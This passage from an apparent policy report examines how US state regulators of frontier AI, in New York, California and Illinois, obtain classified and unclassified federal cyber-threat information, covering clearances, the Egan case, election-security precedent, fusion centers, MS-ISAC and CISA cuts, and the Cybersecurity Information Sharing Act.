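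Much of the information behind the meeting came from private companies. Anthropic had discussed Mythos's hacking abilities with federal officials before announcing the model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. None of these accounts mentions classified information at the meeting. The officials may have discussed some, but the meeting left no written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog. The post, by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah, proposed that agencies give participants a confidential written summary of any similar meeting in the future.

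Such a summary could also have helped state supervisors, who do not appear in the published accounts of the meeting. States charter 79 percent of American banks, and 92 percent of those are community banks, according to *Remarks by CSBS Chair Rhoshunda Kelly* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly, Mississippi's banking commissioner, chairs the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). Speaking to state and federal supervisors on May 13, five weeks after the meeting, she called for better coordination and open dialogue. She mentioned AI as a tool that banks might adopt, but did not mention Mythos or a federal briefing.

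The states may have received a briefing despite that silence. Federal and state supervisors talk regularly, and a conversation about a security threat might well be private. State financial regulators had also taken part in a Treasury-led project on AI and cybersecurity that finished in February, according to Taft Stettinius & Hollister. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a federal body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, includes state officials as non-voting members. FSOC (2026) lists supervisors from North Dakota and Rhode Island among those at its July 15 meeting. What the states learned about Mythos in April, if anything, is not public.

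At an earlier council meeting, apparently in December 2025, North Dakota's banking commissioner called information-sharing among regulators essential to protecting financial firms from cyberattacks (Kruse, in *FSOC State Banking Supervisor Representative Commissioner Lise Kruse Statement*). By May, many of the largest banks were working with federal intelligence agencies to map out threats, according to Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had postponed some cybersecurity examinations to give banks time to strengthen their defenses.

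The OCC was also running its own trial of Mythos. A state supervisor would have learned more about how quickly the model could find flaws in a community bank's software from a similar trial than from a report about foreign hackers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks "of all sizes" were concerned about access to Mythos, according to GARP (2026). Anthropic controlled that access, which was separate from permission to see classified information.

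### New York's letters to financial firms

On May 21, New York's Department of Financial Services published two letters to the banks, credit unions, insurers and other firms it regulates, which number more than 3,000 according to Cybersecurity Dive. One letter covered frontier AI models, and the other listed precautions for periods of unusually high cyber risk. President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*, so New York issued its advice before the federal order was in place.

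The letters asked firms to update their risk assessments and consider precautions such as fixing known software flaws faster, especially in systems connected to the internet, and testing AI-written code before using it. They also recommended that firms identify which outside suppliers they depend on, work with those suppliers to fix serious weaknesses, improve monitoring for suspicious activity, and test backups and emergency plans.

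The department's guidance created no new legal requirements, but firms had reason to take it seriously. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) matches each main recommendation to a duty in the state's existing cybersecurity regulation. That regulation requires a firm to review its risk assessment every year and whenever new technology materially changes its cyber risk. The department has cited earlier letters of this kind when settling enforcement cases. A bank that ignored the advice might have to explain to an examiner why it had not considered repairing its systems faster.

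The department let each firm decide how much to do in response to the letter. A large bank with hundreds of suppliers and a small insurance broker could reach different conclusions based on what they knew about their own systems, and the bank might also have information from federal agencies. New York could therefore give useful advice without estimating how many attacks each firm should expect. But a firm could underestimate its risk, and the department would need to notice this in an examination.

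The AI letter described the danger in general terms. As quoted by Sidley, it warned that some frontier models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding and exploiting software flaws. The most powerful models were not yet widely available, but might be soon. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues think Anthropic's announcement of Mythos probably prompted the letter (*NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*, 2026). That announcement was public, as was Google's report earlier in May of the first case it knew of in which attackers used a technique developed by AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

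These law firms' detailed summaries mention no classified source. A public letter could not lawfully have quoted one, so little can be inferred about what officials had heard in private. But the public evidence was enough to justify the advice, because repairing known flaws and testing backups are worthwhile even if a firm expects only one serious attack a year.

National authorities gave similar warnings around the same time. On May 15, Britain's Treasury, central bank and financial regulator urged firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks using frontier AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to ABA Banking Journal's *‘Five Eyes’ nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026). These five countries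 share intelligence closely, so their agencies probably had better information than New York's financial regulator. Their public warning was more urgent than New York's "soon" but otherwise similar. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which had tested Mythos, had already warned in May that attackers might have such tools within a few months.

A classified briefing could have made New York's advice more specific. If federal officials knew that a hacking group was using an AI model to attack one brand of banking software, the department could have urged firms to check that software first, provided the officials let it pass on an unclassified warning. A briefing could also have helped the department decide whether to go beyond advice. Suppose it was considering an order to repair every serious flaw within 48 hours. At an average of $100,000 for each of 3,000 firms, the order would cost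 $300 million, and rushed repairs might interrupt payments. The department would have good reason to ask first whether an attack was likely in the next few days or the next few years.

New York did not issue such an order, so its letters do not show whether a state can set expensive, binding rules without intelligence. No public evidence shows how many firms followed the advice or whether it prevented any attacks.

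## How state officials get clearances and what they may do with secrets

State officials can get security clearances, and many already have them. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) wrote in March 2026 that most of the states' chief election officials held Secret clearances and many held Top Secret ones. Classified threat information is therefore not closed to the states, though the small offices that read frontier AI reports may have less access to it. A regulator in one of those offices who had a clearance would still find it hard to base a rule on what she learned.

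### The steps to a clearance

President Obama set the basic rules in *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which covers state, local, tribal and private-sector personnel. The Department of Homeland Security's directive *Classified National Security Information Program for State, Local, Tribal and Private Sector* (2012) tells agencies how to apply the order. The department's regulations still applied the order in February 2026.

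A state cannot grant security clearances to its own employees. A federal agency has to sponsor a state official, which means recommending her for access, and it normally pays for the process. Before sponsoring her, the agency should consider whether it could remove the classified parts and give her an unclassified version, a practice called "write-for-release". If that would be enough, she does not need a clearance. Otherwise she must have a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for classified information and a job in which she can use it.

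The directive discourages agencies from clearing people just in case of an emergency, because Executive Order 13526 already allows an agency head to disclose classified information to someone without a clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A state AI office that expected to need classified information only in a crisis would therefore have a weak case for clearances.

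Some state officials fit the program better than others. The directive lists senior emergency managers, police and public health officials, and other senior staff who advise the governor on homeland security among the people an agency may consider. The heads of the California and Illinois emergency agencies that receive AI incident reports clearly fit. New York gave the work to a financial regulator, and the list does not mention financial regulators. The order itself covers elected or appointed state officials in general, so a federal agency could probably sponsor the head of New York's AI office. But the agency would have to decide that she needed the information for a counterterrorism or homeland security mission, because the directive limits access to such work.

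The official then undergoes the same background investigation as a federal employee, and the agency may not add requirements for state staff. Only US citizens qualify, so a state that hired a Canadian machine-learning researcher to read companies' safety frameworks could not get him cleared under this program.

State officials can ordinarily get clearances only up to Secret. The tightest restrictions apply to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that agencies keep under extra controls, usually to protect the source or method behind it.

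| Type of access | Which state officials may get it | Where the documents may be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Those with a demonstrated and foreseeable need | A state facility that federal officials have inspected and approved |
| Top Secret | The state's homeland security adviser, members of federally sponsored groups, and others whose expertise or role requires it | A facility that a federal agency manages full time |
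| SCI | Members of federally sponsored groups, and others whose expertise or role requires it | A special secure facility under direct federal control |

The directive also allows officials to use SCI only within the federally sponsored effort for which they received access. If a state regulator read an intercepted message while serving on a federal task force on model theft, she could not use it to write a state rule, even if she never mentioned the message.

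Federal agencies must accept clearances granted by other agencies, but the need-to-know rule still applies to each document. An agency can also mark a document so that nobody may pass it on without its permission. If the NSA marked a finding this way, Homeland Security would need its permission before briefing a California official on it.

A state that wants to store Secret material must sign a security agreement, pass a federal inspection and appoint a cleared employee to manage security. Officials can discuss the material only in rooms that a federal agency has surveyed. Before a meeting, they must unplug any equipment that could transmit a signal and check that nobody outside the room can understand a normal conversation. They may type classified information only into computers that a federal agency has approved for it. A small AI office could avoid much of this work by using an approved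 room at a fusion center, where state and federal officials already share threat information.

Officials can also lose access. The sponsoring agency must check periodically that an official still needs it, and an official who leaves her job must ask whether her clearance will continue. If she moved from the state's emergency agency to a legislative committee, for example, her sponsor might decide that she no longer needed to see threat reports.

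### The exception for governors

A governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement may receive classified information for a counterterrorism or homeland security mission without a background investigation, unless federal officials find conduct that makes the governor untrustworthy. The governor cannot transfer this privilege. Federal agencies can also withhold particular information, such as evidence from an investigation that might involve the governor or the governor's office.

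Governor Newsom could therefore have received a classified briefing on frontier AI before deciding whether to sign SB 1047, if federal officials had been willing to give him one. His veto message does not mention a briefing. A governor can also act on a secret more freely than a regulator can, because signing or vetoing a bill does not require a file of supporting evidence. But Newsom could not have shared what he learned with the aides who advised him on the bill unless they had clearances and a need to know.

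### Federal control over access

A state has little recourse if the federal government refuses to clear one of its officials. The leading case on clearances, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose two convictions, and past drinking problems. He lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the removal of federal employees.

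The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials have to predict whether a person might reveal secrets, and he thought they should err on the side of denying clearance. He traced the president's control over secrets mainly to the constitutional role of commander in chief.

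Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Some read Blackmun's language as giving the president complete authority over classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). Fisher objected in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that the case was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. If he is right, Congress has more room to legislate on who gets access. Courts have also repeatedly had to consider whether they can hear a claim that a clearance denial violated someone's constitutional rights, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* explains.

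Egan was a federal employee, so his case does not directly settle what would happen to a state official, but she would probably do no better. Congress has told federal agencies to share information about terrorism with the states (6 U.S.C. 482), but they have to share classified information only as far as the president "considers necessary". President George W. Bush's 2003 order carrying out that law made decisions about a state official's access "conclusive and not subject to review or appeal". A state fighting the administration over preemption would therefore depend on that same administration for its clearances.

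### Election officials after 2016

The best-documented precedent comes from elections, which states run and foreign governments sometimes attack. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Targeting of Election Infrastructure During the 2016 Election* (2018) called Russia's activity against the states' systems in 2016 an "unprecedented, coordinated cyber campaign." The committee's fuller account, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), found no evidence that anyone had changed a vote.

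On June 23, 2016, Russian hackers got into Illinois's voter registration database. State staff noticed unusual traffic on July 12 and took the database offline the next day. The FBI contacted them later that month. On August 18, the FBI sent state technical staff an unclassified alert that listed internet addresses the attackers had used but did not name Russia. Homeland Security and MS-ISAC asked states to search their records for those addresses. Those searches and the department's own analysis found 20 more states with connections to at least one of the addresses.

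The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the federal warnings "did not provide enough information or go to the right people". Technical staff could block the addresses but had no clear reason to treat this alert as more serious than any other. They knew how the attackers had tried to get in, but nobody had told them that a foreign government was behind it. This is good evidence that threat information can change how hard a state works to protect itself.

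Some of the failures had little to do with secrecy. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that technical staff in one state received a notice from MS-ISAC but did not share it with the rest of the state government. In another state, a private contractor concluded that Russia was responsible. Homeland Security also depended on the states for most of the information it examined, so it might not have known about an attack on a state that had searched its records badly.

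States were slow to learn what the Department of Homeland Security believed about Russia's role. In June 2017, the director of the Illinois elections board testified that nobody had definitively told his state that Russia was responsible, although the department was highly confident of it. In September 2017, ten months after the election, the department told state election officials whether their states were among the 21 it believed Russia had targeted. Officials in at least two of those states told the committee that they had not known they were targeted until someone notified them. Senator Susan Collins said that mistrust between the states and the department had held back information that would have led states to act more aggressively, according to Route Fifty's *Senate committee wraps up investigation, issues election security recommendations* (2018).

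Homeland Security offered to sponsor up to three election officials in each state for clearances, or about 150 people. By March 2018, only about 20 had full clearances. To avoid making the others wait, federal agencies used one-day permissions ("read-ins") to give state election officials a classified briefing that February. The committee recommended that the agencies clear more state officials and declassify information about election threats more quickly.

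Eight years later, clearances had become normal among senior election officials, as the NASS letter shows. By 2019, the Senate Intelligence Committee had already found "great strides" in the department's understanding of state elections. It thought the department's work had probably improved state cybersecurity, especially in states that had used its security assessments. These assessments look for weaknesses in a state's own systems, and a state can benefit from them without intelligence about Russia. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the clearances helped.

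The precedent shows that federal agencies can clear a new group of state officials once they decide that the officials need access. Frontier AI regulators in three states would need far fewer clearances than officials in 50 states, and one-day permissions could cover an urgent briefing. But in 2016 the agencies were responding to a known attack by a known adversary. They may be slower to act for a state AI office that might need classified information only in the future.

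### Clearances without briefings

A clearance is of little use to an official who receives no briefings. After the Trump administration cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that oversees the election clearances, state officials said briefings had become scarce or stopped. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in the year of the interview. *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security* reports that the Democratic secretaries of state of Minnesota and Connecticut said they had asked in 2025 for the briefings to continue and had heard nothing.

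CISA also gave up the election-day situation room it had used to share intelligence with the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress in January 2026 that reports of a retreat were "not accurate". He listed threat briefings among the services CISA still provided, CyberScoop reported. In May, Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's top Democrat, wrote in a letter that election officials were telling him otherwise, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Warns of CISA Election Security Cuts Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

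Federal officials resumed some contact before the November midterms. CISA held a security call with state election officials in August, but it went badly, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. One official asked why states should trust CISA when the secretary of homeland security had threatened to prosecute election officials who did not cooperate with the administration. In a September letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), lawmakers wrote that CISA was only beginning to rebuild its relationships with election officials and rehire essential staff. Route Fifty reported that the administration had assigned two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats, after months of uncertainty about whether anyone had the job.

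States can replace some of what they lost. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm* (2025) reports that one state's election department was working more with the state police and local cybersecurity experts. But Minnesota's Steve Simon pointed out that only the federal government can provide classified briefings. A state AI regulator would face the same limit, because she could hire a company to test a model but could not buy the NSA's intelligence about hackers.

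The number of state AI regulators with clearances is not public, and federal records may be unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found significant reliability problems in the government's overall data on clearances.

### From a Secret assessment to a state rule

Suppose federal officials have cleared the head of New York's AI office and shown her a Secret assessment that hackers working for a foreign government are breaking into cloud companies to steal model weights. Under the RAISE Act, a developer does not have to report a theft of weights if nobody is hurt. She wants a regulation requiring large developers to report, within 72 hours, any intrusion into the systems that hold their weights.

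A state regulator who wants a rule because of a classified threat assessment must first persuade her own colleagues. She cannot describe the assessment to a lawyer or supervisor unless that person has both a clearance and a need to know, and she cannot summarize it in a memo on her office computer. She can say that she considers the rule urgent, and her colleagues may trust her judgment, but if they ask why, she can give only the public reasons.

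New York agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed regulation, explain why it is needed and invite public comments. They must also cite and summarize the studies and reports on which they based it, but she cannot cite the assessment. Even saying that classified evidence supports the rule could warn the hackers that someone has noticed them. If a developer commented that such intrusions are too rare to justify the cost, she could not use what she knows to contradict it. The developer's head of security may also have a clearance and have read the same assessment, in which case neither side could mention the most important fact in the dispute.

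She must therefore support the rule with public evidence, such as published accounts of attacks on cloud companies, incident reports that she can lawfully describe, and testimony from security researchers. The assessment helps her know what to look for. But if there is little public evidence and the assessment is the real basis for the rule, leaving it out would make her explanation misleading and might breach the duty to cite the reports on which the rule is based.

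Her best option is to ask the federal agency for a version she may publish. One unclassified paragraph confirming that hackers are targeting stored model weights would help her more than a long Secret report. If the agency refuses and she believes it has classified too much, she can formally challenge the classification. Executive Order 13526 extends this right to authorized holders outside the agency, forbids retaliation against them, and lets them appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. However, a challenge could take longer than the rulemaking, and she must keep the information secret in the meantime.

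If a journalist used New York's public-records law to request everything behind the rule after its publication, section 482 might block the release of the assessment. Information that a state obtains from a federal agency under this section remains under the agency's control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. This covers unclassified material too, so the regulator needs the agency's permission to publish even an unclassified federal bulletin if the agency shared it under these procedures.

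Section 482 covers "homeland security information", which it defines in terms of terrorism, so information about a foreign government stealing a model for its own military may not qualify. Executive Order 13549 extends the same protection to all information that a federal agency gives a state under its program, but it cites section 482 as its authority. The state's lawyers might have to argue about which provision applied. Either way, she could not lawfully hand over the assessment, because her nondisclosure agreement and other federal secrecy laws would still bind her.

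Finally, a developer might challenge the regulation in state court, arguing that it was arbitrary or that the RAISE Act did not authorize it. The assessment has no bearing on the second argument, which is about the wording of the statute. On the first, a judge would ordinarily look at the reasons and evidence the office had when it adopted the rule. The procedures Congress created for classified evidence in federal criminal trials do not apply to a civil case in state court. The federal government would decide whether the judge could see the assessment, and could try to keep it out of the case by claiming that its disclosure would harm national security.

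Whether the rule survives depends on the strength of the public evidence, not on whether the assessment is correct. A clearance is therefore much less useful to a state that wants to impose a costly rule than the argument about access implies.

These obstacles also protect companies from bad intelligence. In October 2016, the FBI and Homeland Security sent states further lists of suspicious internet addresses, many of which had no connection to Russia. Homeland Security staff told the Senate committee that they had deliberately reported too much because they were so worried about the threat. Over-reporting may be sensible in a warning, which takes little effort to check, but the resulting intelligence would be a poor basis for an expensive rule if the companies bound by it could not see the evidence or point out mistakes.

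The state legislature could avoid some of the difficulty by amending the RAISE Act itself. Legislators do not have to compile a file of evidence as an agency does, and courts usually uphold economic regulation if there is any rational basis for it. But the head of the AI office still could not tell uncleared legislators what she had read, so they would have to rely on her judgment and whatever she could show them in public.

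### Using secrets without citing them

Secret information can influence the many official decisions that never need a public justification, such as which reports a regulator reads first, which companies it questions and which specialists it hires. Connecticut's secretary of state, Stephanie Thomas, said her office had learned from federal briefings what disinformation to expect and had run public information campaigns to counter it. Voters could judge the campaigns' accuracy without knowing what was in the briefings.

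New York's regulator could similarly ask every large developer how it protects weights it stores with cloud companies, and compare the answers with the developers' published safety frameworks. If a developer had promised to encrypt its weights but admitted it had not, she would have unclassified evidence of a violation. The attorney general could use that evidence in court without mentioning the assessment. The answers could also supply the public support her regulation needed.

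This is the best reply to the claim that classified information would be useless to a state regulator, but it has limits. Her questions could give the secret away. If she asked only about one cloud company, the developers would guess that the company had a problem, and the hackers might hear about it. The federal agency might also forbid her to act on the information, as the directive does with SCI outside a federal project. State frontier AI laws also leave officials fewer choices than bank supervision does. An examiner at New York's financial regulator can decide to spend an extra week on a bank's backups, whereas SB 53 does not let California officials reject a weak safety plan.

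Some officials may reasonably prefer not to see classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called access a "mixed blessing", because sharing secrets with cleared people also means keeping them from everyone else. A regulator without a clearance can say anything she works out from public sources, while one with a clearance has to remember where she learned each fact. If a newspaper published a leaked copy of the assessment, it would still be classified, and the cleared regulator could not confirm the story, even to colleagues who had already read it.

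## How federal threat information reaches the states

Most threat information that federal agencies give the states is unclassified, so officials can read it without a clearance. The agencies send it mainly to people who defend computer networks, prevent attacks or manage emergencies. The officials who read frontier AI reports in California, New York and Illinois have a different job, so much of this information would reach them only if a colleague forwarded it.

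Witnesses described the system to a House subcommittee on May 21, 2026. Darby, Tennessee's chief information officer, asked for immediate notice of new threats because attackers could now move through a network in minutes (Darby 2026). Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said federal agencies share information about who the attackers are, what they want, the internet addresses they use, the software flaws they could exploit, and ways to guard against them. He said only the federal government can provide some of this information.

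| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | Classification | Does it reach an AI regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centers | Federal intelligence, police reports, local incidents | Police, emergency managers, analysts | Mostly unclassified, some Secret | If someone forwards it |
| Governors' homeland security advisors | Briefings on physical and cyber threats | The advisor, who can brief the governor | Up to Top Secret | If the advisor can pass on an unclassified version |
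| Homeland Security Information Network | Bulletins, documents, live updates during events | Approved users | Sensitive but unclassified | If Homeland Security approves the regulator as a user |
| Tear lines | The main point of a classified report, without its sources | Whoever the agency chooses | Unclassified, sometimes restricted | If an agency writes one about AI and sends it |
| CISA advisories | Software flaws and hackers' methods | Mostly the public | Unclassified | Yes, but CISA writes them for network defenders |
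| MS-ISAC | Alerts, malicious addresses, defensive advice | Member governments | Unclassified | Possibly, through a state's membership |
| Developers' briefings | What models can do, how people misuse them | Officials the company invites | Unclassified | If the company invites the regulator |

### Fusion centers and governors' advisors

A fusion center is an office, run by a state or a large city, where police, emergency managers and federal officers share what they know about threats. States set up most of them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and there are now about 80. The Department of Homeland Security posts intelligence officers there to bring in federal reports and send local ones to Washington. Most of what a center distributes is unclassified, though its staff with security clearances can usually read Secret reports on a federal network.

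Suppose an engineer at a water company tells a fusion center that an AI agent has got into the company's pump controls. An analyst there can check whether federal agencies have seen the same method elsewhere and warn other water companies that day. The analyst has no particular reason to ask who developed the model or whether the developer followed its published safety framework. An AI regulator would want to know both, but might never hear about the attack.

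California has the most direct route for threat information, because Cal OES both receives the AI incident reports and oversees the state's fusion centers. In February 2026, New York created a director of security and intelligence in the governor's office to oversee its cybersecurity and intelligence work. The director, Colin Ahern, can pass a warning to the AI office, but that office is in a separate agency, the Department of Financial Services.

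Ahern told the subcommittee that states were getting less cyber threat intelligence, and of lower quality, from CISA and Homeland Security's intelligence office. He said cleared officials were also receiving classified briefings less often. He was asking Congress for money, and he works for a Democratic governor at odds with the administration, but his account matches what election officials from both parties have said. Florida's chief information officer, Warren Sponholtz, did not report a decline at the same hearing. He called federal intelligence essential because no state could see threats across the whole country alone.

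Each governor also has a homeland security advisor, who is often the first person a federal agency calls. Advisors from 40 states, territories and the District of Columbia met in Arlington, Virginia, on August 26 and 27, 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Homeland Security Advisors Council 2026 Summer Meeting* (2026), they met CISA's acting head, Nick Andersen, and discussed the work of fusion centers and Homeland Security's field intelligence staff. They also talked with several leading AI companies and an Energy Department office about protecting critical infrastructure, including how frontier models might affect cybersecurity.

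The association's summary doesn't mention state frontier AI laws. In a joint session with governors' cybersecurity advisors, the advisors discussed AI policy, but only how states should introduce AI into their own systems. Advisors could still help a regulator. If one heard in a classified briefing that a foreign service was targeting AI laboratories, they could ask the agency for a version to share with the state's AI office.

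### Unclassified versions and public warnings

Such a version is usually a tear line, a short passage that gives the main point of a classified report without revealing how the agency learned it. The name comes from paper reports, in which the passage was printed below a line where a reader could tear the page.

For example, a Secret report might say that an informant in a foreign intelligence service has heard of a plan to bribe an engineer at a particular AI company to copy its model weights. The tear line might say only that foreign services are trying to recruit AI company staff who can reach model weights. A state regulator could then ask every large developer how many employees can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice if one did. But the regulator could not tell which company was in danger or how reliable the source was, so the tear line would be little help in deciding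 whether an expensive rule was worth its cost.

An unclassified warning can leave out too much. The FBI's 2016 alert to the states, for example, did not name Russia. A tear line, the version of an intelligence report written for wider sharing, is not automatically public, because the issuing agency may restrict it to official use.

Homeland Security distributes much of its restricted unclassified material through the Homeland Security Information Network, a secure website with separate areas for police, emergency managers, intelligence analysts and other groups. Users need approval for the areas they want to enter. An AI regulator could apply without a clearance, but the areas are organized around existing professions. In a general emergency management area, she might learn that a hospital network had failed but nothing about the model that attacked it.

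CISA's advisories are easier to get because the agency publishes most of them. They describe hackers' methods and the software flaws they are exploiting, and recommend repairs. Sponholtz said a generic alert was not enough for a network defender, who needs to know which systems are exposed and how urgently to act. A regulator's complaint is that an advisory seldom estimates how many attacks to expect in a year, though it may establish that hackers are using AI to attack water utilities, which could support a rule.

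States can partly fill that gap for cyberattacks by keeping their own counts of attacks. New York requires local governments and public authorities to report cybersecurity incidents to its homeland security division within 72 hours. Ahern said the state had received 202 of these reports by May 8, 2026. The division's response team handled 157 local incidents in roughly the first four months of 2026, compared with 145 in all of 2025. He attributed the increase partly to better reporting. A victim may not know whether the attacker used an AI model, so the totals are a better measure of how often attacks occur than of how much AI helps attackers.

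### MS-ISAC after the loss of federal money

For more than 20 years, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gave state and local governments free warnings about cyberattacks. Its members send it data from their networks, including from nearly 1,100 sensors that watch for intruders. When one member finds a new kind of attack, MS-ISAC can alert the others. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for much of it.

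In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget. According to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025), the center continued on emergency funding until its agreement with CISA ended that September. It then began charging for membership. The Center for Internet Security has also covered some of the cost, which an MS-ISAC executive put at about $1 million a month in the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

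Membership fell about 70 percent, from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 21 states and two territories remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky left because it did not think membership was worth the price. Michigan, where legislators have introduced a frontier AI bill, also left.

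The effect of the federal funding cuts on the quality of the warnings is less clear. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* rated the effect on its threat intelligence as minimal overall and positive in some respects. The center now sells memberships, so it has an interest in saying this, but it may be right. It told Cybersecurity Dive that its main sources of data had shrunk only slightly. The warnings could be as good as before but reach far fewer people. The governments that left include small ones with nobody else to warn them.

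The administration at first also barred states from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. It later reversed this, and the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that states could use the grants for dues. Senator Warner's bill would go further and resume federal funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). By November 2026, 16 states had bought memberships that cover every level of government in the state, up from 15 in June, according to NACo.

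The decline matters less for frontier AI regulation than it appears from these numbers. MS-ISAC's alerts help counties block hackers, and a regulator could still check a company's safety framework without them. But if the state wanted to know whether AI-assisted attacks on schools were increasing, MS-ISAC would be one of the few organizations with data from many states. That data now comes from a smaller group of members, who can afford to pay and may be better defended than those who left.

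### CISA's losses and the two senators' letters

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. The administration's budget for the next fiscal year proposed cutting as much as $707 million more and up to 766 full-time jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. CISA showed signs of changing course in May 2026, when Andersen told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. He was still acting director when the governors' advisors met in August.

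In April 2026, two sources told Axios that CISA, the main federal agency for warning states about cyberattacks, did not have access to Mythos, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, so some of the agency's knowledge of the model came from the company that built it. Britain's AI Security Institute made some of the best evidence public on April 13, when it published its own evaluation of Mythos. The evaluation found, as Jain told the subcommittee, that the model could carry out multi-step attacks that would take a person days, and that it was particularly good at attacking small, weakly defended systems, a description that fits many state and local networks.

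Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on May 7 that the department had no effective plan to coordinate with state and local governments on AI-enabled hacking. His letter, published by the Senate Democrats (2026), asked six questions. They covered how the department would:

- help states assess the risks to critical infrastructure
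- share information about AI-discovered flaws in real time
- get repairs to the right owners of vulnerable systems
- speed up the repairs
- provide secure places to test systems
- advise states on hiring and training

Schumer asked the department for a plan by July 1. It does not appear to have published a reply. Executive Order 14409, issued less than four weeks after his letter, addressed part of his request by directing the department to help state and local authorities get defensive tools. Schumer had not asked how the department would inform the state officials who regulate AI developers.

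In a June 4 letter, Warner (2026) told governors that "the federal backstop" had diminished and that they should act without waiting for it. He recommended working more closely with fusion centers, auditing critical infrastructure to find the weakest operators, and paying for their repairs. This was sensible advice, since a state can find an unrepaired water system without a federal briefing. But fusion centers cannot replace lost federal intelligence, because much of what they pass on about foreign hackers comes from Washington.

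### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies hold much of the information that federal agencies pass to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains that the act lets the federal government collect and distribute threat information, and that companies share it voluntarily with the government and one another. The act makes companies more willing to share by giving them some protection from lawsuits and exempting the shared information from public-records laws.

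The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. It had already lapsed twice, for six weeks in the fall of 2025 and for a few days before Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reported its renewal on February 3, 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap funding bill then moved the next deadline from September 30 to December 11.

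The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on what he regards as CISA's past interference with free speech. On November 1, 35 business groups urged Congress to pass the ten-year version, partly because AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.

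The act also limits how regulators may use "cyber threat indicators", which are technical facts about an attack or a weakness, such as a malicious address or a way around a security control. A state may not use an indicator shared with it under the act to regulate "the lawful activity" of a company, including through enforcement actions, according to the text on GovInfo. However, agencies whose authority specifically concerns preventing or reducing cybersecurity threats to information systems may use the indicators to inform regulations about those systems, according to the section reproduced on Justia.

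Suppose a developer tells CISA how hackers reached a server that held its model weights, and CISA passes the technical details to New York. The Department of Financial Services could probably use them to improve its cybersecurity regulation for banks, because that use fits the exception. It is less clear that the department's AI office could use them to write a rule under the RAISE Act, because that law also covers weapons and loss of control. The exception is more likely to cover a rule about securing weights than one about biology.

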